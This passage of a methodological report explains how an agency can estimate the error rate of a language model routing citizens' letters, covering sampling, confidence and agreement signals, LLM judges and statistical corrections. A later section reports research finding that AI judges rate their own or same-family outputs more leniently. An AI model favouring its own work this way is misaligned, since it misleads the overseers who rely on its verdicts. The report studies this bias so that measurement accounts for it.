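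The effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 scores from a collection of documents were worth about 217 independent scores for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the value that only 5% exceed. An agency that records both ordinary and severe errors should therefore calculate ρ separately for each.

With few documents, the standard correction for clustering may not be enough. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with several questions per text and found that the corrected intervals still missed the true value too often. Only a Bayesian model of the grouping performed well at every sample size. Anglin found that when texts are grouped by author, intervals must use the effective sample size and be widened further if there are few authors.

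The agency drew its own 400 letters one at a time from the whole month's pool, so the ordinary formula still holds for that month's error rate, even if some senders wrote several letters. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to sample like that, or to label one output per document.

### What a small sample can settle

A few hundred labels, or even a few dozen, can be enough, depending on the decision. The agency's 400 labels are enough to reject the claim that the model misroutes fewer than 5% of letters, or that it misroutes as many as 15%. They imply between about 1,100 and 2,200 misrouted letters a month, which is precise enough to plan how many staff will be needed to deal with them. But 400 labels are too few to show whether the rate is below 10%. If a second sample of 400 the next month had 40 errors, the increase from 8% to 10% could easily be chance, since the interval for the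 change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 6.

Even 30 labels can be enough to show that the error rate is too high. If 12 of the 30 outputs are wrong, the interval is 25% to 58%, and the agency should rewrite its prompt before paying for more labels. Two errors in 30 are much less informative, because the true rate could be 2% or 20%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar argument about safety tests in which people try to get a model to produce harmful output. Kaur argues that such tests have some value and calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Passing 520 trials without a failure is about 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to distinguish those two rates. The calculation assumes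 independent trials, and it applies to real use only if the test inputs resemble real ones.

Choosing between prompts is harder than rejecting a bad one. Arawjo tried eight prompts for sorting support tickets on 120 tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate a small test. The prompt with the highest score on 20 tickets was suboptimal in 43% of draws. Using intervals that allowed for all 28 comparisons between prompts, Arawjo could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 tickets, compared with 97% of draws of 80. Even with 80 tickets, most of the other prompts could not be ruled out.

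## Estimates that use no human labels

Staff at the agency have read only 400 of the month's 20,000 outputs. With little effort, they can learn something about the other 19,600 by asking the model how confident it is, running it several times on the same letter, or comparing its answers with another model's. Researchers have used each of these signals to estimate the error rate. Some estimates have been within two or three percentage points of the true rate and others have been off by 40, and checking whether an estimate is accurate requires human labels.

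### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose many citizens write about damp in council housing, and the model sends all of these letters to the housing department. They are all correct if the agency's written rule gives damp to housing, and all errors if it gives damp to environmental health. The letters, the model's answers and its confidence are the same either way. A formula that uses only those three things will produce the same error rate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. (The agency could show the rule to a second language model and ask it to check the answers, but the estimate would then depend on how well that model applies the rule.)

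Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that no method can determine a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assuming something about how those data differ from the original labelled data.

Even a set of labels proves little about the outputs outside it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what the labels establish without any assumptions about the rest. The agency knows of 32 errors, and any number of the 19,600 unread outputs could be wrong, so the error rate is between 0.2% and 98.2%. The narrower interval of 5.7% to 11.1% depends on drawing the 400 letters at random, which the agency can ensure, whereas estimates from confidence or agreement depend on the pattern of the model's errors, which it can't control.

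A small calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose two models each decide whether a letter is urgent, yes or no. They have the same error rate e, and they disagree on 10% of letters. On a yes-or-no question, two models disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If both are wrong on a share s of the letters, each is wrong alone on e − s, so:

disagreement = 2(e − s), which gives e = disagreement/2 + s

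If the models err independently, s is e × e. The equation becomes 2e(1 − e) = 0.10, so e is about 5.3%. The equation has a second solution, 94.7%, which the agency can exclude only by assuming that the models do better than guessing. If half of each model's errors are shared with the other, s is e/2 and e is 10%. Over 20,000 letters, each model would give about 1,060 wrong answers in the first case and 2,000 in the second, with the same disagreement rate.

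The disagreement rate does set a minimum for the error rate. Since s can't be negative, e must be at least 5%. More generally, the models' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, even when questions have many possible answers or the models differ in quality.

### The model's own confidence

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability it gave to its answer can serve as a confidence score, if the supplier reveals it. Otherwise, the user can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) defines a third score, P(True), as the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether its previous answer is correct.

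The average of any of these scores over the pool estimates accuracy. The estimate is right if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of answers given 90% confidence are correct.

Researchers tried label-free estimates on image classifiers before they tried them on chatbots. Image classifiers tend to be overconfident, and *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedies. One is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The developer picks the constant that makes average confidence match accuracy on a labelled set.

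Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, instead uses the labelled set to choose a threshold. The agency found 32 errors among 400 labelled outputs, so it would set the threshold at the score that 32 of them fall below, though these need not be the 32 wrong ones. If 2,400 of the next month's 20,000 outputs fall below the same score, the estimated error rate is 12%. This assumes that the relationship between scores and errors stays the same when the letters change.

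Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, predicted a classifier's accuracy from summary statistics of the images instead of confidence scores. They made 3,000 altered versions of a labelled set of handwritten digits, with new backgrounds, rotations and other changes, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each. They then trained a small neural network on 2,000 of these versions to predict accuracy from the statistics. On two collections of real digits, it predicted accuracies of 64.1% and 27.5%, and the true figures were 64.1% and 25.5%. Estimating accuracy by counting the images above a fixed confidence threshold was typically off by 18 to 26 points, depending on the threshold. Deng and Zheng warn that their method would still produce an estimate, but a wrong one, for a collection with entirely different classes.

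Results were less impressive with more test sets. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) came second in a contest with 100 test sets, as they describe in *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation*. Their entry had a typical error of 6.9 points, compared with 10.7 for the best method the organisers supplied. On the validation data, average thresholded confidence was off by 7.8 points and a plain confidence score by 7.0.

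These image methods also start from a labelled set for the task, which many users of language models lack. Without one, they have to use the model's confidence without correcting it. Choi and colleagues did this for eight models answering multiple-choice questions about images and text. All eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. Choosing a better model doesn't reliably help. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

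A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones well and still give a poor estimate of the error rate. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 99 trivia questions. For DeepSeek Flash, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher P(True) than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. But P(True) averaged 78% when 91% of the answers were right, so estimating the error rate from that average would have given 22% instead of 9%.

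The confidence that the models stated with their answers did much better, averaging within 5 points of the true accuracy for both models. This is encouraging, but each model made fewer than ten errors, and trivia questions are very different from an agency's letters. The scores also depended on wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, the scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold.

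Other results are worse. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.04) with their accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73 after the models were trained to predict their own accuracy, though the researchers also changed how they obtained the confidence score. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, looked at the probability a model assigns to its answer, comparing the same models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering. This probability could be higher for correct answers when the mode was off and higher for wrong answers when it was on.

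### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing might give a different answer each time. Self-consistency is the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer. If the model sends a letter to the parks department in four runs out of five, its self-consistency on that letter is 80%.

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so semantic entropy first groups them by meaning. If p is the share of answers in each group, then:

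semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Five answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, while five answers split three, one and one across three meanings have an entropy of 0.95. Entropy can't be converted directly into an error rate, and it is more useful for deciding which outputs people should label.

If the agency uses self-consistency to estimate accuracy, it assumes that the model is wrong about as often as its answers vary. Ding (2026) tested this assumption in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers that 53 computer science students had collected, with 50 answers to each question in each run. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

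| Model | Questions | Average self-consistency | Most common answer right | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 89% | 48% | 41 points |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 46% | 17% | 29 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | GPQA | 79% | 58% | 21 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | AIME | 61% | 44% | 17 points |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA but no more accurate than its smaller version. When at least 80% of its runs agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of the agreement arose because the model tended to pick options in certain positions. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and these questions are hard for it, so the gaps between agreement and accuracy are probably larger than a letter-routing agency would see. But a smaller check on three later Claude models found the same kind of overconfidence.

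A model that misunderstands something will usually misunderstand it again. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested models from two leading families on financial questions and found that 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of 0.8 or more. Reasoning seems to make this worse. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, turning on the reasoning mode made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match.

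Agreement between repeated runs is more useful for picking out reliable answers than for estimating how many are wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied four AI agents and accepted an answer only if three runs gave the same one. For three of the agents, this raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points but left around 40% of the questions unanswered. But when agreement was used to estimate the probability that an answer was right, the estimate was off by 9 to 17 points on average.

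*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that self-consistency tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of models and datasets, and describes a way to estimate self-consistency with fewer runs. The method saves money, but it can't correct for answers that are consistently wrong.

The most accurate recent estimates come from *Operadic consistency* (2026), which scores a model's consistency on questions that take several steps. The score predicted a model's accuracy on a dataset to within 3.0 points on average. But to convert the score into an accuracy, the researchers needed eleven other models whose accuracy on the same dataset they already knew. Those accuracies came from labelled questions, and an agency with the labels could measure its own model directly.

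### Comparing different models

A second model from another company may not share the first one's misunderstandings. If the two models in the urgency example made mistakes independently, each would have an error rate of 5.3%. But measurements on real models show that independence is a poor assumption.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers matched more often when both models came from the same company. They also matched more often when both models were more accurate, even across different companies and designs, so using two of the best models is not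 a good way to get independent answers.

Models' errors can overlap even more in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

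Some of this overlap may come from the questions themselves. A tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models, so random choice is a rather low baseline. The cause doesn't matter for estimating an error rate, because agreement on a wrong answer can't be told apart from agreement on a right one. None of these studies gives the share of errors that two models would have in common on the agency's letters, but 5.3% is very probably too low.

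### Working out each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement

With three or more raters, researchers can estimate each one's error rate separately. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for human observers that researchers now apply to language models. It treats the true label of each item as unknown and gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of each answer given each true label.

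The calculation usually starts by treating the majority answer as true. It then estimates how common each label is and how often each rater errs. It uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to raters that seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer the yes-or-no question about urgency, err independently, and are as likely to err on urgent letters as on others. Let g be 1 − 2e for each model. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that:

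2 × (agreement of A and B) − 1 = g(A) × g(B)

The same holds for the other two pairs, so the three agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown error rates. Suppose A and B agree on 90% of letters, as the two models did before, and C agrees with each of them on 77%. Solving the equations gives error rates of 5.3% each for A and B and about 20% for C.

But suppose that A and B come from the same company and each err on 20% of letters, including 15% of all letters on which both err. C errs on 5%, independently of the others. A and B would still agree on 90% of letters, and C would still agree with each of them on 77%. The method would again rate A and B as accurate and C as poor, even though C is the most accurate of the three.

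*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that language models break the independence assumption of Dawid and Skene's method because they share training data and design. The problem is likely to be worse when the raters are one model with several prompts, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) allows. That guide recommends the method for at least three raters with modest agreement (kappa below 0.6). In *FUSE* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method did consistently worse than the paper's new method for combining several models' verdicts without labels.

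With only two raters, the pattern of agreement is not enough to determine their error rates, even if their errors are independent. Two yes-or-no raters produce three independent numbers, but the general method has five unknowns: how common "yes" is, and two error rates for each rater. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with two language models and started the calculation from 400 human labels, as many as the agency used to estimate its error rate directly.

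### Adding a few labels

Semi-supervised model evaluation combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled examples and several models' scores. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues designed it for classifiers that give a probability for each class (*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, 2025).

For each true class, the method estimates how the models' scores are distributed. For example, all the models might usually give "urgent" a high probability when a letter is urgent. The method chooses the distributions that make the observed scores and labels most likely. For a labelled example, it uses the joint probability of the scores and the known class, and for an unlabelled example, it sums that probability over every possible class. The fitted distributions then give the probability of each class for each unlabelled example. The method draws labels from these probabilities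 many times, calculates each model's accuracy against each set of labels, and averages the results over all the draws.

Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, it uses the models' full scores instead of just their chosen answers, and it doesn't assume that the models err independently. But it relies on the scores differing between classes. If every model confidently misreads the same kind of letter, the scores will resemble those for letters they read correctly, and 20 labels may not include an example of the mistake.

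On five yes-or-no tasks in health care, content moderation and other fields, 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples gave accuracy estimates that were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. The error was 5.6 times smaller than with the labels alone when there were 20 labels, 3.0 times smaller with 50 and 1.6 times smaller with 100. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, matching the error achieved with 100 labels would take roughly 260 labels alone. The gain was smaller for text classifiers built on language models, where the error was 2.3 times smaller than with labels alone, averaged over tasks and measures.

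This is a substantial saving for a team that can get only 20 or 50 labels and already runs several models. The agency would gain less, because its 400 labels are well beyond the most that Shanmugam and colleagues tried, and the advantage had already fallen sharply by 100. They also drew the labelled and unlabelled examples from the same population, so 50 labels from March might not help interpret scores on letters that arrive in December.

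## Using another language model as the judge

Confidence scores and agreement rates do not account for the agency's written rule. A judge can apply the rule because its prompt includes it. Judging all 20,000 letters in a month is cheap, so the main difficulty is that some of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

### Setting up a judge

Besides the rule, the prompt contains the input and the output. It should also contain anything a human labeller would look up, such as a list of each department's duties. It may include a reference answer, which people have already checked. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, while judges that have only a reference give low scores to right answers that the reference omits. The agency has no reference answers for most of its letters, so the judge has to work without one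 for those.

Yes-or-no verdicts are the easiest to compare with human labels. A score from 1 to 5 carries more information, but the agency would then have to decide which scores count as wrong. If an output has to meet several requirements, the judge can give a separate yes-or-no verdict on each. In many studies of judges, the judge instead picks the better of two answers. That is useful for choosing between two models, but it doesn't give an error rate, because both answers may be wrong.

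Most judges are ordinary language models that write a short explanation and then a verdict. Typed decision models, which are newer, return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight typed models with seven ordinary judges. The typical ordinary judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much per verdict as the typed models and took six times as long.

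### When checking is easier than answering

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Someone who can't solve an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see whether it works. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult maths problems, and people marked the same steps. The models' verdicts matched the people's more often than the models' steps were correct. A judge that accepted every step would match the people exactly as often as the steps were correct, so this result shows only that the models judged better than they would have by accepting everything.

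Letter routing offers less of this advantage. To check whether a letter belongs with housing, the judge has to work out which department is responsible, as the deployed model did. If both models would send damp complaints to housing when they belong with environmental health, the judge will accept the mistake. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own company or family.

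A more capable judge solves only part of the problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models and found that those better at solving problems were generally more accurate judges, but also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models. The agency may gain more by giving the judge information that the deployed model didn't have, such as recently returned letters with the departments' reasons.

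### How often judges are wrong

The clearest warning comes from the National University of Singapore, where Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judge one another's feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. With "positive" meaning wrong, as for the agency's judge, that is a TPR below 25% and an FPR below 4%. (The study itself uses "positive" for valid feedback, so its rates have the opposite names.)

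Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, so its J was 0.37. A judge that catches less than a quarter of the invalid feedback has a J below 0.25. About a tenth of all verdicts were missing or unusable, mostly because the judges did not follow the required format.

These models are now old, and the task was hard because a judge had to work out what the student was trying to do. But accepting wrong answers is a common fault in judges. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models, found that 60–65% of the mistakes its three best judges made were of this kind.

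Some judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on legal answers with people's verdicts. People judged 28.0% of the answers wrong, while the judge flagged 37.9%. It caught 97% of the wrong answers but also flagged 15% of the right ones, including some that were not specific enough.

A judge can also do well on one model's outputs and badly on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark biology answers from two models. Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3, an older member of its own family. The family connection can't fully explain this gap, because Mistral Large, from a different company, showed a similar one (0.38 and 0.09). On maths answers, J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. An agency therefore can't rely on published error rates for a judge, and has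 to measure them again whenever it replaces the judge or the deployed model.

### Preference for related outputs

Many judges rate their own outputs too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names does not fix this, since these rankings were already anonymous, and adding the names made the gap slightly smaller.

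The agency's judge gives yes-or-no verdicts instead of rankings, which seems to reduce self-preference bias without removing it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. When an output broke a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. The difference was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges on the instruction-following test, but for most of them on a coding test. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two outputs directly. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, also found that judges were somewhat more lenient towards models from their own family when judging single outputs.

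Some of this apparent favouritism probably arises because a model tends to answer hard questions wrongly and is also likely to misjudge answers to those questions, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for output quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good outputs from bad ones.

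The reason a judge misses an error matters little for estimating an error rate, because the error goes uncounted either way. It makes sense to choose a judge from a different company, not just a different model from the same one. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open models in which no judge saw its own answers. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did.

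### Length, order, tone and wording

A judge's verdict can depend on features of an output that are unrelated to its correctness, such as length. In the medical rankings, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may have deserved their higher rank, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished the review by doctors that could settle this. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges preferred the longer answer 4.7 percentage points more than people did on average. When people called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 69% of the time.

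Judges don't always favour longer answers. When Lukassen and colleagues compared original answers with padded versions, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding but the five judges from 2026 penalised it. In the same study, the 2026 judges were much less sensitive to the order of the two answers than the two judges from 2024. For the 2024 judges, swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than asking again in the same order did, compared with at most 6 more for the 2026 judges.

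The order of the answers still affects some models' verdicts. Swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts in the study by Awuni and colleagues. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), it reversed 14.7% of verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges. Newer judges were also no less sensitive than older ones to emotional language or made-up citations. For the typical decision model, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut accuracy from 99% to 42%.

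These biases matter little for the agency, because its judge is given one output at a time, so order can't affect it, and each output is just the name of a department, so tone doesn't vary. But a team judging summaries or replies to customers should record features such as length in its labelled sample and check whether the judge's mistakes depend on them. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a regression model that estimates such biases along with the main result.

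A judge's verdicts can also change when the outputs stay the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then ran the same comparison again. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result changed for 21.2% of the prompts, so a judge's total can be fairly stable even when many of its individual verdicts are not. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, and dropping some other instructions, changed many more results and lowered the score by 4.09 points. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rewording a request made verdicts less consistent on all four tasks. Because wording can change the verdicts, the agency should finalise the judge's prompt before measuring its error rates.

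### Using several judges

A majority vote cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, but judges share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and judges from different families shared at least as many errors as judges from the same family. Mixing language-model judges with decision models may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the language models repeated nearly all the errors a decision model had made with high confidence.

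When most judges accept too much invalid work, a majority vote will too. In the Singapore study, a majority of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. But Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

### Why agreement with people says so little

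Teams often report how frequently a judge agrees with people, but when problems are rare, a judge can agree often without detecting any. The agency's judge agrees 93.5% of the time, and one that never flagged anything would agree 92% of the time. In the Singapore figures, 7.5% of the feedback is invalid. A judge that catches a quarter of it and wrongly rejects 4% of the valid feedback agrees with the experts 90.7% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% for a judge that accepts everything.

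Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but its value depends on how common errors are. The agency's judge has a kappa of 0.61 when 8% of outputs are wrong. With the same TPR and FPR, kappa would be 0.21 if 1% were wrong and 0.73 if 30% were. J would be 0.70 in all three cases, because TPR and FPR are calculated separately, one from the wrong outputs and the other from the right ones.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a real choice between two judges, tested on 1,000 outputs of which 8.3% violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other outputs. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B agreed with the human labels more often (90% against 85%), but A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). They recommend choosing by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and ranks judges identically. In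 simulations where judges ranked five models by how often each misbehaved, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for choosing by ordinary agreement.

A judge with a high J can still miscount the errors. Judge A flagged 20% of the outputs and judge B 12%, so B came closer to the true 8.3%. J also doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. A judge with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 5% has the same J as one with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 25%. If 8% of the agency's letters go to the wrong department, the first judge misses 400 of them a month and wrongly flags 920 correctly routed ones. The second misses 80 but wrongly flags 4,600. The agency should report both the TPR and the FPR, with their intervals.

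### False findings at high agreement

High agreement can be especially misleading when a team compares two groups of outputs, such as those from an old prompt and a new one. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that did not differ, using judges with various biases, and ran standard statistical tests on the judges' raw scores. These tests should produce false positives 5% of the time. For many measures of agreement on ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

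This is probably because random mistakes partly hide a systematic one. Suppose a judge makes few random mistakes but scores long outputs slightly too high. Its scores will agree closely with people's, but if the new prompt produces longer outputs, the length bias will show up in the test as an improvement. A noisier judge with the same bias would agree less with people but also be less likely to produce a statistically significant result.

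For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk of false findings, but at a kappa of 0.81 the tests still gave them about 37% of the time.

Arawjo also found a case in real data, a set of 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six judges had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings, which counts as "substantial" agreement. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p < 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated the essays on one topic, by 0.15 points.

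### What the raw flag rate gets wrong

The simplest way to use a judge is to run it on the whole pool and report the flag rate. The formula for labelling mistakes applies to judges too, with e again standing for the true error rate:

flag rate = TPR × e + FPR × (1 − e) = FPR + J × e

When errors are rare, the judge wrongly flags more correct outputs than it misses errors, so the flag rate is higher than the true error rate. Even if the deployed model made no errors, the agency's judge would flag 4.9% of its outputs. When errors are common, the judge misses more of them than it raises false alarms, and the flag rate is too low. These mistakes cancel out when the error rate e = FPR / (1 − J), which is 16% for the agency's judge.

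The table compares this judge with a lenient one, similar to many in the Singapore study, and with the strict judge of legal answers.

| | TPR | FPR | Flag rate if 1% are wrong | If 8% are wrong | If 30% are wrong | Flag rate is right at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's judge | 75% | 4.9% | 5.6% | 10.5% | 25.9% | 16% |
| Lenient judge | 25% | 4% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 10.3% | 5% |
| Strict judge | 97% | 15% | 15.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 82% |

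All three judges overstate error rates below some threshold and understate those above it, but the threshold differs greatly between judges. At the agency's error rate of about 8%, the lenient judge would understate the model's error rate and the strict judge would greatly overstate it.

Judging more outputs doesn't help. The agency's judge flagged 2,000 of the month's 20,000 outputs, or 10%, and the usual 95% interval for that figure is 9.6% to 10.4%. This is much narrower than the interval from the 400 human labels, but it excludes their estimate of 8%. The 10% is a precise estimate of how often the judge flags outputs, which is a different quantity from the error rate.

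The flag rate also understates improvements. If a better prompt cut the error rate from 8% to 4%, the flag rate would fall only from 10.5% to 7.7%, because the flag rate changes by J times the change in the error rate. Since the agency has measured its judge's TPR and FPR, it can solve the equation for e and correct the count, if those measurements are sound.

### Tuning a judge without spoiling the measurement

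A judge's first prompt rarely works well, so teams compare the judge's verdicts with human labels, look at the disagreements and revise the prompt. They can no longer use those labels to measure the judge's accuracy, so they need a second set. Arawjo advises keeping the two sets completely separate, and counts even informal adjustments as tuning, such as rewording an instruction after glancing at a few disagreements. Collot and colleagues give the same advice about choosing the score above which a judge flags an output.

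Suppose the agency writes ten versions of its judge's prompt, each of which would catch 75% of errors in the long run, and tries them all on the 32 wrong outputs in the audit sample. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of them will catch about 86% of those 32 on average, by luck. The agency would then report a TPR of 86% for a judge whose true TPR is 75%. Real versions of a prompt would share many mistakes, which would reduce the exaggeration but not remove it.

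The labels used to measure the judge have to come from a random sample, but the labels used to tune it don't. A hundred random letters would contain only about eight errors, too few to learn much from, so the agency can add letters that departments returned and difficult cases written by its experts to the tuning set. Once the agency has settled on a prompt and a version of the judge, it runs the judge on the audit sample. If it dislikes the result and revises the prompt, the 400 outputs in that sample become tuning data, and the agency needs newly labelled outputs to measure the revised judge.

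## Correcting the judge's count with its measured error rates

The audit sample shows how often the judge flags correct letters and misses wrong ones, so the agency can estimate the number of wrong letters from the judge's 2,000 flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the calculation in 1978 for medical screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

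If every letter were right, the judge would still flag 4.9% of them, or 978. It flagged 1,022 more than that. With a TPR of 75%, each wrong letter adds 0.70 flags on average. Dividing 1,022 by 0.70 gives about 1,460 wrong letters, or 7.3% of the pool. As a formula:

error rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (10% − 4.9%) / (75% − 4.9%) = 7.3%

This is the earlier equation for the flag rate, solved for the error rate. The denominator is Youden's J.

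The corrected rate is much closer than the raw 10% to the 8% that people found, but this is weak confirmation because the TPR and FPR come from the same 400 labels as the 8%. The judge flagged 10.5% of those 400 outputs, and putting 10.5% into the formula returns exactly 8%. The judge's flag rate in the pool is half a point lower, so the corrected rate is 0.5 / 0.70, or about 0.7 points, below 8%.

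### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the variance in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). With f for the flag rate, N for the size of the pool and e for the corrected error rate, it is approximately:

variance = [ f(1 − f)/N + (1 − e)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(right outputs labelled) + e² × TPR(1 − TPR)/(wrong outputs labelled) ] / J²

Each term in the square brackets comes from one of the three measured rates. The table shows how many percentage points each term contributes for the agency.

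| Measured rate | Outputs behind it | Its standard error | Shift in the result if it is off by 1 point | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 20,000 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| FPR | 368 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| TPR | 32 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

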